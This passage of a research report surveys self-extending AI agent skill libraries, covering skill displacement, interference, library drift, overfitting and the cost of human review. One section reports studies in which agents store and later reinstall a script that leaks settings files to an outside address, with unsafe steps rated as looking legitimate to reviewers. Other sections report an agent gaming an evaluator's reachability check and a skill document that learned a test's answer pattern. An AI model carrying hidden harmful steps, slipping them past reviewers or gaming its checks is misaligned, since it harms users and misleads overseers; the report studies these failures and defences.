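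To measure this kind of loss, Yan and colleagues listed requirements from each skill that a competent model would not normally meet without the skill. With only the original skill installed, the agents met 57.3% of its main requirements. Adding the similar skill lowered this rate by 2.6 points overall, and by 5.6 points for requirements the similar skill did not share. The average loss is small because most runs still used the original skill. The loss would be hard to notice, since the agent's final message named the similar skill in only 0.9% of the runs that used it.

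An acceptance test could miss the same kind of loss. If the kitchen robot has two functions for putting things in the box, one that lowers the item gently and one that drops it, a test that checks only whether the item is in the box will pass both.

In the same study, the agent switched to the original skill in 96% of cases when software blocked its first attempt to open the similar one. But the software needs a way to identify which of the two the user wants.

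An agent with a large skill library may also fail to complete its task. In *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, Song and Wei (2026) tested two Claude models with only the skills known to help with a task, and with larger libraries that included those skills. The share of tasks passed fell by 8 percentage points with 52 skills, 14 points with 102 and 21 points with 202. In one task, counting coins in a video game, the agent chose a general skill for extracting video frames in all 26 runs and never used the right one.

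Song and Wei attribute 14 points of the 21-point drop to agents choosing skills differently (95% interval 6 to 26) and the other 7 to the longer prompt (−13 to 25), so the longer prompt may have had no effect. Most of the change in choice came from agents using no skill at all, which rose from 12.0% to 38.5% of runs. Runs that used a wrong skill, alone or with a right one, rose from none to 8.9%. The study covers only tasks where a skill had clearly helped, so the average drop over all tasks would be smaller.

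The larger library made the agent worse, but all 202 of its skills may have been sound. A reviewer could have checked each one correctly and still approved the library.

### The same skill in different libraries

If a skill's effect depends on what else is in the library, then a reviewer can't measure its value once and file the result. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this by removing skills from a library one at a time. Their agent answers questions about long conversations, and its skills are short written instructions about what to store in its memory. If V(B) is the agent's score with library B, the contribution of skill s is

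Δₛ(B) = V(B) − V(B without s).

A positive value means the agent does better with the skill than without it. Zhao and colleagues used the same questions for both scores.

The agent's ordinary acceptance rule had admitted a new skill for recording people's preferred activities because the agent's overall score had risen by 0.006. In the audit, which could measure each skill's contribution only to within about 0.04, the new skill contributed −0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero. The `insert` skill, which records new facts, contributed the most, at 0.084. But when the researchers removed another skill, which records how facts relate to one another, `insert`'s contribution fell to 0.018. That drop is probably real, though it is not much larger than the audit's margin of error.

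Better measurement would reduce the noise, but the acceptance rule could still miss an old skill that a new one has made harmful. Suppose an agent scores 60 with its old library and 62 after gaining a new skill. One of the old skills may now clash with the new one, so that the agent would score 65 if the old skill were removed. Comparing 62 with 60 can't reveal this, however precise the two figures are. Zhao and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any rule that uses only the total scores before and after a change. The Governor's check for regressions in Skill2Real gives more detail than a total score, but it can't show that every older function still helps.

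Over three training runs, the ordinary rule accepted 6 of 12 proposed skills. Each had passed when it was proposed, but together the six lowered the agent's score by an average of 1.38 points across three tests. Scores fell by 3.5 and 3.1 points on two of the tests and rose by 2.5 on the third.

Zhao and colleagues propose a stricter rule that also removes random groups of skills and measures how much performance the agent loses per skill removed. Removing groups can expose skills that matter only in combination. A library of ten skills has 1,024 subsets and one of twenty has more than a million, so the rule samples eight groups at each decision instead of testing every subset. The rule accepted only one of 12 proposals, and the agent scored one to three points higher than the original on four tests. The sampling added about 5% to a 20-hour training run.

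A skill's effect depends on the setting as well as the library. `insert` helped with conversations, but its estimated contribution was −0.035 on questions that require combining facts from several documents. The uncertainty range includes zero, so this is only weak evidence that the skill was harmful there.

The audit would suit a library of functions, and researchers could run it in a simulator. Removing a function also breaks its callers, so the audit would need adjusting. Without `put_in_box`, the kitchen robot loses `clear_table` too. The measured loss would be the value of everything built on the function, which is useful to know but different from the value of its own ten lines.

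### Trained prompts that work alone and fail together

The most extreme failures come from skills that contain no readable text. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studies *soft prompts*, short blocks of numbers placed before a language model's input. Training adjusts these numbers while the model's weights stay fixed. Each block teaches the model one simple operation on a string of digits or a record. For example, one moves the first digit to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps the digits in each neighbouring pair, turning 66473782 into 66747328.

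The researchers put two blocks into the same prompt and asked for the combined result. Average accuracy did not exceed 7.6% on any of the seven models. When they instead ran the first operation and then ran the second on its output, accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%. Of the 72 digit skills they trained, 70 would have passed if tested individually, but every pair they examined interfered. Written instructions for the record edits did better on the largest model, but 10 of 29 pairs still interfered.

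A skill could also depend on the particular partner it had trained with. On two models, the researchers retrained skills alongside fixed partners until the pairs worked, with median accuracies of 98.0% and 95.3%. When they replaced each partner with another block that performed the same operation and scored at least 90% by itself, accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. The researchers added this test after seeing earlier results, so it needs repeating.

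When the researchers repaired a combination by adjusting one block on eight examples of the combined task, the combination improved, but the block's median accuracy at its own operation fell to between 0.9% and 23.0%. Including examples of the original operation in the repair kept that median at 88.9% or above, but took twice as many examples. Repairs also helped little when a skill was combined with a new partner. In one library with a small model, repaired skills reached 90.4% with the partners used in the repair and 10.4% with a partner left out of it, compared with 5.7% before any repair.

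These skills were trained soft prompts, not code, and the main result should not apply to a sequence of function calls. When `put_in_drawer` calls `pick` and then `open_drawer`, the first function finishes before the second begins, much as in the runs that took the operations one at a time. The results about replacement and repair have closer parallels in code, such as the repair to `open_drawer` that broke `put_in_drawer`. The researchers present their findings as a reason to test code libraries for such failures, not as evidence of how those tests would turn out.

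### From packages to functions that call one another

Registry skills are mostly independent packages by different people, and they are combined only when a model happens to use them together. Functions in a self-written library call one another by name. This makes some combinations easier to review, because the call to `put_in_box` appears in the code of `clear_table`, and software can list every such call. It also removes one source of error, because a similar function added later can't displace one that the code already calls, whereas it can when a model chooses afresh. The findings on displacement therefore apply to a function library only when the model picks functions for a new program.

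But a fault in one function also affects every function that calls it, and the kitchen robot's functions share one gripper. These risks differ from the misuse of files and networks behind the estimate that 4% of pairs are risky, so that estimate can't be applied to a robot. The share of robot functions that disturb one another could be much higher or lower.

A search of robotics preprints found no comparable measurement for a library of robot code. Robotics researchers usually classify failures in other ways. *ReSkill* (2026) describes a robot library whose records attribute each failure to a particular step and cause, such as an empty grasp. If the robot drops a cup because `open_drawer` opened the gripper, such a record could easily attribute the fault to one function when it arises from two. *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models* (2026) traces failures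 mainly to undefined variables, incorrect calls to primitives and motion-planning problems. None of these categories isolates failures that occur only when skills run together.

Designers try to prevent such problems. The prompt that extracts new skills in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* allows at most two per successful task and warns that overlapping ones "pollute the library and confuse later planners". *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Teach and Grow that admits a skill only after it succeeds from starting states held back for the test. The survey concludes that a useful library depends as much on how people test and retire revisions as on how the agent generates them. These rules are sensible, but they don't show how often approved functions interfere with each other. The closest evidence from robots is a single incident, the DynaHarness revision that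 harmed stove tasks.

Researchers could measure the rate in simulation. If functions A and B succeed on their own with probabilities P_A and P_B, and neither affects the other, running A and then B should succeed with probability P_A × P_B. Two functions that each work 95% of the time should succeed together about 90% of the time, and a much lower figure would indicate interference. *When Skills Fail to Compose* uses essentially this test for its digit skills. A library of 30 functions has 870 ordered pairs, so testing each pair ten times would take 8,700 simulated attempts. Ten runs would be enough to expose a pair that nearly always fails, such as `pick` followed by the repaired `open_drawer`, provided the judge checks whether the cup is still in the gripper.

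## What happens to a library over many rounds of self-extension

An agent that extends its own skill library works in a feedback loop. The skills already in the library influence the programs the model writes next, and the programs that succeed supply new skills. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, write one round of this loop as

Lₜ₊₁ = E(Lₜ, Qₜ, Tₜ),

where Lₜ is the library in round t, Qₜ is the set of tasks the agent attempts, Tₜ is the record of those attempts, and E is the method that updates the library. The record depends on the library too, since the agent used it on those tasks. An error in an early skill can therefore reach every later version of the library.

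As a library grows, the agent may complete fewer tasks, it may do more harm, or its code may become harder for people to understand. Papers tend to merge these problems, but each can happen without the others. New skills could make the kitchen robot clear the table faster but handle the glasses more roughly, and a function could work every time even if nobody could follow its code. Researchers have measured task success and harm over repeated rounds. To assess how understandable the code is, they have measured only its size and structure, not whether people could follow it.

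### How an early error spreads

Suppose the kitchen robot needs a function for putting things in the sink, and the model retrieves `put_in_box` as a guide. It copies the body, changes the destination and keeps the 20-centimetre drop. The new function passes its acceptance test because the test uses a spoon, which the drop doesn't break. The library now holds two functions that drop things, so the model is more likely to retrieve one that does so the next time it needs an example of putting an item down. Repairing a shared function would fix the problem for every caller, but somebody has to find and repair each copy separately.

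In the earlier example of a lenient judge, about 15% of stored skills were bad. If a new function relies on three stored functions, and each has an independent 15% chance of being bad, the chance that at least one is bad is

1 − 0.85³ ≈ 39%.

The new function must still pass its own test, and it will fail if the fault shows up in that run. If the fault stays hidden, the new function passes, which can make the old function look more reliable. A library that ranks skills by past success would count a success for `put_in_box` each time a caller drops a spoon safely, and would then offer it more often.

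The loop spreads good code in the same way, as it did with SEAR's routine for gripping the rim of a bowl. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether a library improves or decays over many rounds.

### Skills written by models and by people

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills help agents on 84 tasks in 11 fields, including software and healthcare. The skills were documents, some with scripts attached, and a program checked each result. Agents attempted the tasks with no skills, with skills they wrote themselves, and with skills curated by people. Curated skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points across seven combinations of model and agent software, although they lowered it on 16 of the tasks. Self-written skills gave no benefit on average.

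Later papers cite different figures for the self-written skills. Jiang and colleagues give a loss of 1.3 points, while Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, give a gain of 0.0. The loss of 1.3 is the measured result. Five of the seven combinations included this condition, and their pass rates changed as follows:

| Model | No skills | Self-written skills | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
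| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.0% | 21.6% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.6% | 32.0% | +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3% | 15.2% | −2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.6% | 25.0% | −5.6 |
| Average | 22.3% | 21.0% | −1.3 |

The figure of 0.0 probably comes from the abstract of *SkillsBench*, which says only that self-written skills "provide no benefit on average". Subtracting the published averages of 24.3% and 21.0% gives a loss of 3.3 points, but the 24.3% covers all seven combinations and the 21.0% only five. Most of the measured loss comes from GPT-5.2. The four Claude models lost an average of 0.3 points.

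The agents behind these figures all wrote their skills before attempting the task, so they couldn't learn from results or discard bad advice. The figures therefore don't show how a library grows through experience. *Skill∞* (2026) tests software that repeatedly revises machine-written skills. With the OpenAI model GPT-6 Luna, the pass rate on SkillsBench was 45.5% without skills, 42.9% with the usual self-written skills, 56.4% with human-curated skills and 60.7% with the revised skills. Without the self-improvement step, the same system reached 55.9%.

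The revised skills did much better than the curated ones in mathematics (92.0% against 40.0%) and software engineering (65.7% against 47.1%), but worse in cybersecurity (51.4% against 68.6%), natural science and finance. These results show that models can write useful skills. However, the system wrote skills specific to each task, so the results do not show that a library of such skills stays useful as it grows.

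### A hundred rounds with managed retirement

Zhang and colleagues call it *library drift* when an agent does worse with its library than with no skills at all. They propose that this happens in stages. First, the agent keeps adding skills without checking whether they help. As the library fills, similar and outdated skills crowd out useful ones in the search results. A bad skill then misleads the model without causing an error message, so the failure looks as if the task was just hard.

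Ratchet manages a library of written instructions, called skills, for solving Python exercises. Its exercises came from a standard set of 378, excluding those that Claude Opus 4.7 solved in all five trial runs. Of the 100 picked from the rest, the agent practised on 60 and was tested on the other 40. Ratchet writes a new skill when at least three failures share a pattern, whereas Voyager stores successes. For each exercise, the software draws up a shortlist of skills, and a model chooses one or none.

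Ratchet keeps at most 50 active skills, and gives each skill s the score

c(s) = (successes − failures) / uses.

Ratchet retires a skill that has been used at least 100 times and scores −0.10 or lower, meaning that 45% or fewer of its uses succeeded. When a new skill would exceed the limit of 50 skills, Ratchet removes the one with the lowest score.

Over 100 rounds, the success rate on the test exercises rose from 0.258 to 0.584, averaged over the last ten rounds. The model's weights stayed fixed, and the rate barely rose over the rounds when Zhang and colleagues hid the skills from the model, so the library produced the gain. They also tried seven other changes to the system, with three runs of each. The table gives the gain from the first ten rounds to the last ten.

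| Change to the system | Gain in success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.328 |
| Never show a skill to the model | 0.002 |
| Always use the top search result | 0.077 |
| Remove the guide on how to write skills | 0.187 |
| Retire skills after 20 uses unless successes outnumber failures | −0.019 |
| Raise the limit from 50 skills to 100 | 0.317 |
| Stop merging similar failure patterns | 0.374 |
| Allow new skills for patterns already covered | 0.363 |
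| Rewrite the guide every ten rounds | 0.372 |

The model's choice of whether to use a skill seems to have contributed more than the writing guide, which Zhang and colleagues call the most valuable component. In their results, the system lost 0.251 of its gain without that choice and 0.141 without the guide. The duplicate filters did not help, perhaps because the guide already kept the skills fairly consistent.

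Retiring skills too quickly wiped out the gain. The library shrank to two active skills, and the success rate fell slightly in all three runs. Twenty uses are too few to judge a skill fairly, since a skill that works 60% of the time still has about a one in four chance of succeeding in ten or fewer of its first 20 uses. Zhang and colleagues describe the shrunken library as actively harmful, but the average loss was less than one of the 40 test exercises.

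The experiment shows that an agent can keep a library useful for 100 rounds. It is much weaker evidence that an unmanaged library decays, because no variant let the library grow without limit or kept every skill. Doubling the limit left the average gain almost unchanged, although the three runs varied widely, from 0.172 to 0.440.

The retirement rule also has a flaw that would matter in other settings, because it scores a skill on how often the agent succeeds with it rather than on how much the skill helps. If the agent solves 10% of a group of hard exercises without help and 40% with a certain skill, the skill scores −0.20 and Ratchet retires it. Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical guarantee that the success rate cannot fall more than about 0.35 below its no-skill level. Their agent started at 0.258, so even a fall to zero would satisfy the guarantee.

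### Rules that fit the last few tasks

A growing skill can become better at familiar tasks and worse at slightly different ones. *SKILLEVOREG* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tracked this effect in SkillOpt, which repeatedly edits a single document of instructions. SkillOpt made eight passes through 80 spreadsheet tasks. After each pass, the researchers tested the document on 40 similar tasks and on 40 that required the same kinds of operation in workbooks with a different structure, such as more sheets.

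| After pass | Success on similar workbooks | Success on different workbooks | Length relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.83% | 12.50% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 54.17% | 46.67% | 13.9 |
| 8 | 61.67% | 37.50% | 23.6 |

Between the fourth pass and the eighth, results got worse on 13 of the 40 tasks with different workbooks and better on five. The document was still far more useful than at the start, but its later additions mostly suited the workbooks already used in learning. The table's results all come from one learning run, which Nie and colleagues evaluated three times, so other runs may not peak at the fourth pass.

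They also found that the number of lines in the document that set conditions grew from 1 to 85, which is consistent with the system adding a special case after each failure. Nie and colleagues call the general problem *skill-evolution overfitting*, by analogy with trained models that learn accidental details of their training data. It includes extra rules that bring no wider benefit, general instructions based on quirks of recent tasks, and edits that break earlier behaviour.

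A short edit can break something without making the document noticeably longer, so Nie and colleagues designed a test for such edits. The software starts with a task that both the old and new versions can do, changes the task to target the edit, and runs both versions again. If the old version still succeeds and the new one does worse, the software reports a regression and attempts one repair. For the repaired `open_drawer`, a good test of this kind would start with a tea towel in the gripper.

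The test found 12 regressions across the experiments and led to nine changes. In one regression, an edit to a skill for resolving software dependencies lowered the score on an altered task from 1.0 to 0.8. Regressions therefore occur after edits that otherwise look sound, but we can't tell how often edits cause them without knowing how many updates were tested.

The full SkillEvoReg method also hides random parts of the skill while a model proposes an edit, so that the edit depends less on the exact wording around it. When a change adds a lot of structure, the method has a model merge, rewrite or delete the new material and closely related passages. In a separate spreadsheet experiment, it finished with a score of 59.25% and a document of 2,341 tokens (the units in which models process text), while plain SkillOpt finished with 47.00% and 6,060 tokens.

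Shorter skills did not always score higher. On a mathematics test, SkillEvoReg finished at 30.18% and plain SkillOpt at 36.41%. SkillOpt's document had come to contain repeated advice to favour an answer option saying that a stronger result could be proved, which was the right answer to 92 of the 217 questions. SkillEvoReg had consolidated the repeated advice. A human editor who cut the repetition might also have lowered the score, though the advice would be useless on a test with a different pattern of answers.

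Robot libraries show a similar mix of overall gains and losses on particular tasks. ASPIRE's library from 90 tasks raised average success on unseen long tasks. But on an altered version of a task involving a stove and a moka pot, Lu and colleagues found that the robot's success rate was 68% with a library built from 50 tasks and 26% with the larger one. *RoboBridge* compared its full system with a version that added entries but never revised them. The add-only version succeeded on 44% and 57% of attempts in two sets of tests, against 83% and 94% for the full system. Both libraries hold mainly documents, so these results are weak evidence about calls between functions, but they suggest that a robot's stored advice needs revision.

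### Unsafe procedures that outlast the request

An agent can also become more useful and more dangerous at the same time. In an example from Mao and colleagues, a user asks a coding agent to install a script that sends a project's local settings files to an outside address whenever it runs, and to save the script as the team's standard. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard scripts in a fresh copy of the project. This request is harmless, but the agent retrieves the skill and installs the leaking script again.

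For this to happen, the agent has to store the harmful step, retrieve it later and follow it. Mao and colleagues recorded each of these events separately. They gave agents 25 sequences of 21 tasks, starting every task in a new container with a new conversation so that only the skill library carried over. For the first 18 tasks, each sequence alternated three malicious tasks with three related harmless ones. The last three tasks were harmless and took place in a new session.

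The study covered 21 combinations of four agents and six ways of updating skills, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7. Every combination stored unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the final session, and 15 caused harm there. Other researchers had designed these ordinary updating methods to make agents more capable. But half of the learning tasks were malicious, and these caused most of the harm. When Mao and colleagues replaced them with harmless tasks, the average rate of harm in the final session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. The study therefore shows that ordinary updating can preserve a harmful procedure, but it doesn't show that long practice on harmless tasks makes an agent dangerous.

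Task success would have been a poor warning sign of harm. Updating raised completion of harmless tasks during learning in 15 of the 21 combinations, and raised compliance with malicious requests in 17. In 12 of the 15 combinations that caused harm in the final session, the agent also completed more useful work in that session than it did without learned skills.

Reading the skills might not have been enough to catch the unsafe steps either. A model rated how legitimate these steps would look to a reviewer, on a scale from 1 to 5. For AutoSkill, one of the updating methods, the average was about 4 on all four agents. Human reviewers might be harder to fool than this rating implies, but the settings files example shows why such a step could pass. Copying files to a team server is normal for a script, so the reviewer would need to know that this server is outside the organisation to see the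 problem.

Mao and colleagues also varied the amount of malicious experience for two of the combinations. In the final session, harm occurred on 16.0% of tasks with no malicious experience, 35.3% after three malicious tasks and 41.3% after nine. The 16.0% rate is far above the 1.5% average in the harmless-only test, so these two combinations may be unusual. The first three malicious tasks accounted for most of the increase, and further harmless practice did not remove it. Combining malicious and harmless tasks in each update changed the rate of harm by at most 2.5 points compared with separate updates. The agent revised the useful part of a skill but kept the unsafe step.

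When the malicious tasks came first, harm occurred on 40.7% of the harmless tasks during learning, compared with 19.8% when the malicious tasks came last, because more tasks followed the unsafe update. The sequences contained only six updates, however, so they do not show how harm changes over a hundred.

Mao and colleagues built a defence called SafeEvolve that acts both when an agent writes a skill and when it uses one. A model reads each new skill together with its lineage, which this report calls provenance. The lineage records where the skill came from, how it changed, what earlier checks found and what happened when agents used it. The model assigns a risk score and marks unsafe passages. Another model call may delete those passages or narrow a rule that is too general, but may not add text. SafeEvolve accepts the repair if the skill still loads and its risk score has fallen. Otherwise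 it stores the original with the audit attached, so an unsafe skill can still enter the library.

When an agent looks for a skill, SafeEvolve favours skills with high usefulness and low risk. If a task ends in harm, SafeEvolve adds a mark against every skill the agent retrieved for that task, and it retires skills that gather enough marks. The library also has a size limit, and when it is full, SafeEvolve removes the skill with the lowest usefulness minus risk.

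Mao and colleagues tested SafeEvolve on the agent OpenClaw and averaged the results over two updating methods. They compared it with SecureClaw, which uses fixed rules to check and tighten the agent's settings, and with a version of SafeEvolve that received only signals about usefulness. SafeEvolve-UP is a gentler version that replaces a skill only if the repaired one still does well on a small set of harmless tasks.

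| Defence | New skills rated unsafe | Final tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill | Final tasks with harm | Final tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness signals only | 26.1% | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 22.5% | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 18.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 19.3% | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve was clearly the best at keeping unsafe skills out of use. Its advantage in preventing harm is less clear, because in the final session it differed from SecureClaw by only one harmful task out of 150. SafeEvolve also completed far fewer tasks. Removing unsafe skills is still useful, because a skill that did no harm in one session may do harm in the next.

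The version that used only usefulness signals cut harm by more than half, which suggests that general maintenance accounts for much of the benefit. Without SafeEvolve's deletions, harm rose from 4.0% to 7.3%. Without retirement for safety reasons, the agent retrieved unsafe skills on 17.3% of tasks, up from 8.7%, but harm rose only to 5.3% and the agent completed 60.7% of its tasks. Retiring a skill removes its useful steps along with the unsafe one.

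SafeEvolve did little to stop the agent from obeying a malicious request in the first place. The compliance rate was 66.0%, compared with 70.4% without a defence. Models judged the outcomes, though an independent judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 93.6% of the 450 runs the annotators checked. All the results come from agents that use computers, and a robot would need a judge that could recognise physical harm.

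### 123 rounds in a simulated kitchen

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a robot skill library over many rounds. The main task was to take mustard and mayonnaise from a counter and put them on the top shelf of a fridge, moving anything already there. OpenAI models wrote the task programs, improved the skills, and found and installed other models that the skills could call. People could repair what Wang calls the harness (the tests, the memory and the description of the robot) but could not write skills.

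Over 123 rounds, the agent proposed 847 changes to the library, of which 57 passed their tests. It never completed the fridge task. It sometimes completed a simpler task, putting an item in the sink, but mostly because the gripper opened in the wrong place and the item fell in by chance. A judge that checked only whether the item was in the sink would have counted these accidents as successes.

The agent did make some real improvements. The condiments started out of the robot's view, and once the evaluator reported this correctly, the agent requested a model for choosing viewpoints, repaired a bug in it and built a working search skill. Wang argues that later improvements failed to add up partly because the task had about fifteen steps. Let pⱼ be the chance that step j succeeds if all earlier steps have, and let m be the number of steps. Raising pⱼ by Δpⱼ changes the chance of completing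 the whole task by

ΔS = (p₁ ⋯ pⱼ₋₁) Δpⱼ (pⱼ₊₁ ⋯ pₘ).

Suppose a better grasping function raises success at that step from 50% to 80%. If the robot reaches the grasp in only 5% of runs, and completes the remaining steps after 20% of successful grasps, the success rate for the whole task rises by 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.20, or 0.3 percentage points. The agent would also have little evidence for improving the grasp, since only one run in 20 would test it. In Wang's run, nearly all accepted changes were to perception, the first step. One grasping improvement in round 118 persisted in repeated tests on new scenes, but the robot still completed no tasks in the next five rounds.

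The skill for finding the top shelf shows how a function can become unreadable through reasonable edits. The agent's vision models could detect shelves but could not identify which one was the top. The agent could not change what those models could recognize, so it responded to each new failure by adding a rule about edges, recesses or boundaries, and never by removing one. The function grew to about 3,000 lines with 33 numerical thresholds, and it called an object-finding function that had 48 more.

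The rules never captured what "top" means. All 27 of the agent's attempted fixes solved the same one of two recorded failures and left the other unsolved. In round 36, a fix passed every test and worked for a while, then failed as the task programs and the robot's viewpoints changed. A small vision-language model found the right shelf in all four recorded views that Wang tried. But the agent kept asking for repairs to the existing vision model, and switched to a vision-language model only after a person suggested it.

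Wang did not ask anyone to read the function, so even here the evidence about how well people could understand it is limited to counts of lines and thresholds. Still, most programmers would struggle to say what moving one of 81 thresholds would do. Reviewing each change as it was made would probably not have prevented this, because each time the reviewer would have seen a short rule and a recorded failure that it fixed. The strongest objection was that no set of rules about edges would identify the top shelf, and the reviewer could see that only by looking at the whole function and its history.

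Some edits also broke other skills that called the edited one, and Wang reports that this could happen silently. The function for finding a region called the one for finding objects, and the grasping function called those for moving and approaching. Until late in the run, the test software could not replay a failure from inside a nested call, so it could not test repairs to faults that began there.

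The agent's memory also caused problems. For much of the run, the software treated some requests for new models as code changes, found that they did not move the robot, and recorded them as failed attempts. The agent later read this history, concluded that it had already filed the request, and declined to try again, writing "I do not duplicate that request". Wang addressed this by recording whether the system had tested and rejected an idea, had been unable to test it, or had never tried it, and by counting only a tested rejection against the idea. A provenance record that omits this distinction can mislead both agents and reviewers.

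The study is a single run by one researcher, has no comparison group, and does not measure whether the robot became less safe. Other robots have kept improving over many rounds. RPG, a 2026 system that tests each revision on a set of practice tasks, went from 28.6% to 95.0% success on 22 tasks over fifteen rounds, partly through changes to its prompts.

People made 113 repairs to Wang's harness during the run, about two for each of the agent's accepted library changes. Most of these repairs corrected the information the software gave the agents, the records it kept for them or the behavior it rewarded. In one case, the evaluator treated everything within a sphere around the arm's base as reachable, and the agent learned to park the robot exactly on the sphere's surface, where its later grasps failed.

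## How much work it takes people to review a growing library

Reading the agent's changes would have added to the work of repairing Wang's harness. Incremental review is meant to keep that reading manageable, and simple arithmetic shows when it can.

### Counting the reviews

If a reviewer reads each function once, when it is added, a library of n functions takes n reviews. At ten minutes each, 20 functions take a little over three hours and 200 take about 33 hours. That work is spread out as the library grows, and most teams could find the time for it.

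Checking how functions behave together takes far longer than checking each one alone. A library of n functions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs rises from 190 for 20 functions to 19,900 for 200. At five minutes a pair, checking the larger library would take about 1,660 hours, or 41 working weeks.

Editing a stored function also creates work, because the edit can change the behavior of every function that calls it, directly or through other functions. Suppose the kitchen robot has gained four more skills: `fetch` takes an item out of the drawer, `tidy_cutlery` puts the cutlery away, `lay_table` sets the table, and `reset_kitchen` clears the table, tidies up and lays the table again.

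| Skill | Skills it calls | Direct and indirect callers |
|---|---|---|
| `pick` | none | 5 |
| `open_drawer` | none | 5 |
| `put_in_box` | none | 2 |
| `put_in_drawer` | `pick`, `open_drawer` | 2 |
| `fetch` | `pick`, `open_drawer` | 2 |
| `clear_table` | `put_in_box` | 1 |
| `tidy_cutlery` | `put_in_drawer` | 1 |
| `lay_table` | `fetch` | 1 |
| `reset_kitchen` | `clear_table`, `tidy_cutlery`, `lay_table` | 0 |

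After a two-line repair to `open_drawer`, a careful reviewer has to recheck `put_in_drawer`, `fetch`, `tidy_cutlery`, `lay_table` and `reset_kitchen`. Counting `open_drawer`, that is six of the nine functions. But if `put_in_drawer` and `fetch` still meet their contracts, the reviewer can skip `tidy_cutlery`, `lay_table` and `reset_kitchen`.

The last column adds up to 19 across the nine skills, so a change to a function picked at random affects about two callers. Adding up the functions that each skill depends on also gives 19, because both totals count the same pairs of caller and function. The average number of callers per function therefore always equals the average number of functions a skill depends on. In a library where the average skill depends on 40 others, the average change affects 40 callers, so the more an agent builds on its old functions, the more rechecking each edit requires.

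Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose each approved function is right with probability 0.99 and the errors are independent. A skill that rests on 40 functions then has all of them right with probability

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67.

To raise this to 0.95, reviewers could approve only about one faulty function in every 780.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Most pairs of functions never run in the same program, so nobody needs to check all 19,900. Errors also tend to share causes. For example, the model may repeat one mistake about the gripper in many functions. At the same 1% error rate, the chance that all 40 functions are right can range from 0.60, if no two are ever wrong together, to 0.99, if they are always either all right or all wrong. Some faults are harmless to the caller. If only one in five matters and errors are again independent, the chance that none of the 40 functions has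 a fault that matters is 0.92.

The count of callers can also be too low because it misses functions that affect each other only through the gripper, such as `wipe_spill` and `clear_table`.

### Checking programs built from a small toolbox

*TroVE* (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024), which describes the system whose mathematics functions went almost unused, measured how quickly and accurately people check programs that call stored functions. Six people judged whether a model's solutions to 100 randomly chosen questions about Wikipedia tables were correct. The model had written the solutions in three ways: with basic Python and a standard library for handling tables, with new functions for each question, or with a toolbox shared by all the questions.

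| How the model wrote the solution | Functions created for the full dataset | Average operations per solution | Reviewers' accuracy | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic operations only | none | 24.3 | 77% | 25.5 |
| New functions for each question | 537 | 8.4 | 88% | 30.7 |
| Shared toolbox | 11 | 9.2 | 87% | 17.5 |

People worked 31% faster with the shared toolbox than with basic operations. They were slowest with the one-off functions, presumably because each question came with new code to read, while the 11 shared functions soon became familiar.

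Wang and colleagues also report that the toolbox made verification 13% more accurate. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 10 percentage points with the toolbox and by 11 with the one-off functions. Accuracy therefore seems to have improved because the solutions were shorter, whether or not they shared functions.

The accuracy figures also need a baseline. On the full dataset, only 17% to 21% of the model's solutions were correct. If the 100 questions were typical, someone who rejected every solution unread would have been right about 80% of the time, slightly more often than the people who checked the basic programs. The results don't show how often reviewers accepted a wrong solution, which is the more harmful error for a library.

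The gain in speed is easier to trust, although it comes from only six people, one of whom found the one-off functions quicker to check than the basic operations. It suggests that a small set of shared functions makes each new program quicker to review. But the reviewers judged only finished answers and were not asked to predict what the 11 functions would do with an unseen question.

### A person who accepts every robot skill

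A person judges every new robot skill in LYRA, the system described in *Robotic Ultra-Long-Horizon Manipulation Skills via Human-guided Lifelong Code Generation* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The user explains the skill in ordinary language and approves a function name and parameters. The model writes the code and runs it in a simulator while the user watches. The user then accepts the result, rejects it or says what to change, and tries several variations, such as stacking blocks edge to edge or at an angle.

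The user therefore approves the robot's behaviour and never has to read the code. This works well for visible faults. In one test, a model judged that a system had built a Jenga tower correctly although all its blocks pointed the same way, a mistake a person could see. On six long building tasks, LYRA succeeded 93% of the time with human feedback and 77% with feedback from a model, even though the model had access to the same finished library. But a person watching `open_drawer` run with an empty gripper would have no reason to consider what would happen if the gripper were holding a towel.

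In 90 trials with three users, people took an average of 27.6 seconds per round of feedback, with 7.5 seconds spent deciding and 20.1 seconds typing. A model took 17.6 seconds, most of it deciding. LYRA's library for these tasks held 49 skills. At three rounds per skill, the feedback would have taken people a little over an hour, not counting watching the robot and designing the practice tasks.

Retesting adds to the work as the library grows. When a user extends a skill, LYRA reruns the agent on earlier tasks to check that it still succeeds. If each new skill came with one task and required rerunning all the earlier ones, 49 skills would take 1,176 reruns. A simulator can do most of that without a person if its judge is reliable. The model extends skills partly by adding branches for new cases, which protects old behaviour but makes the functions longer. Wang's 3,000-line shelf finder grew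 in much the same way.

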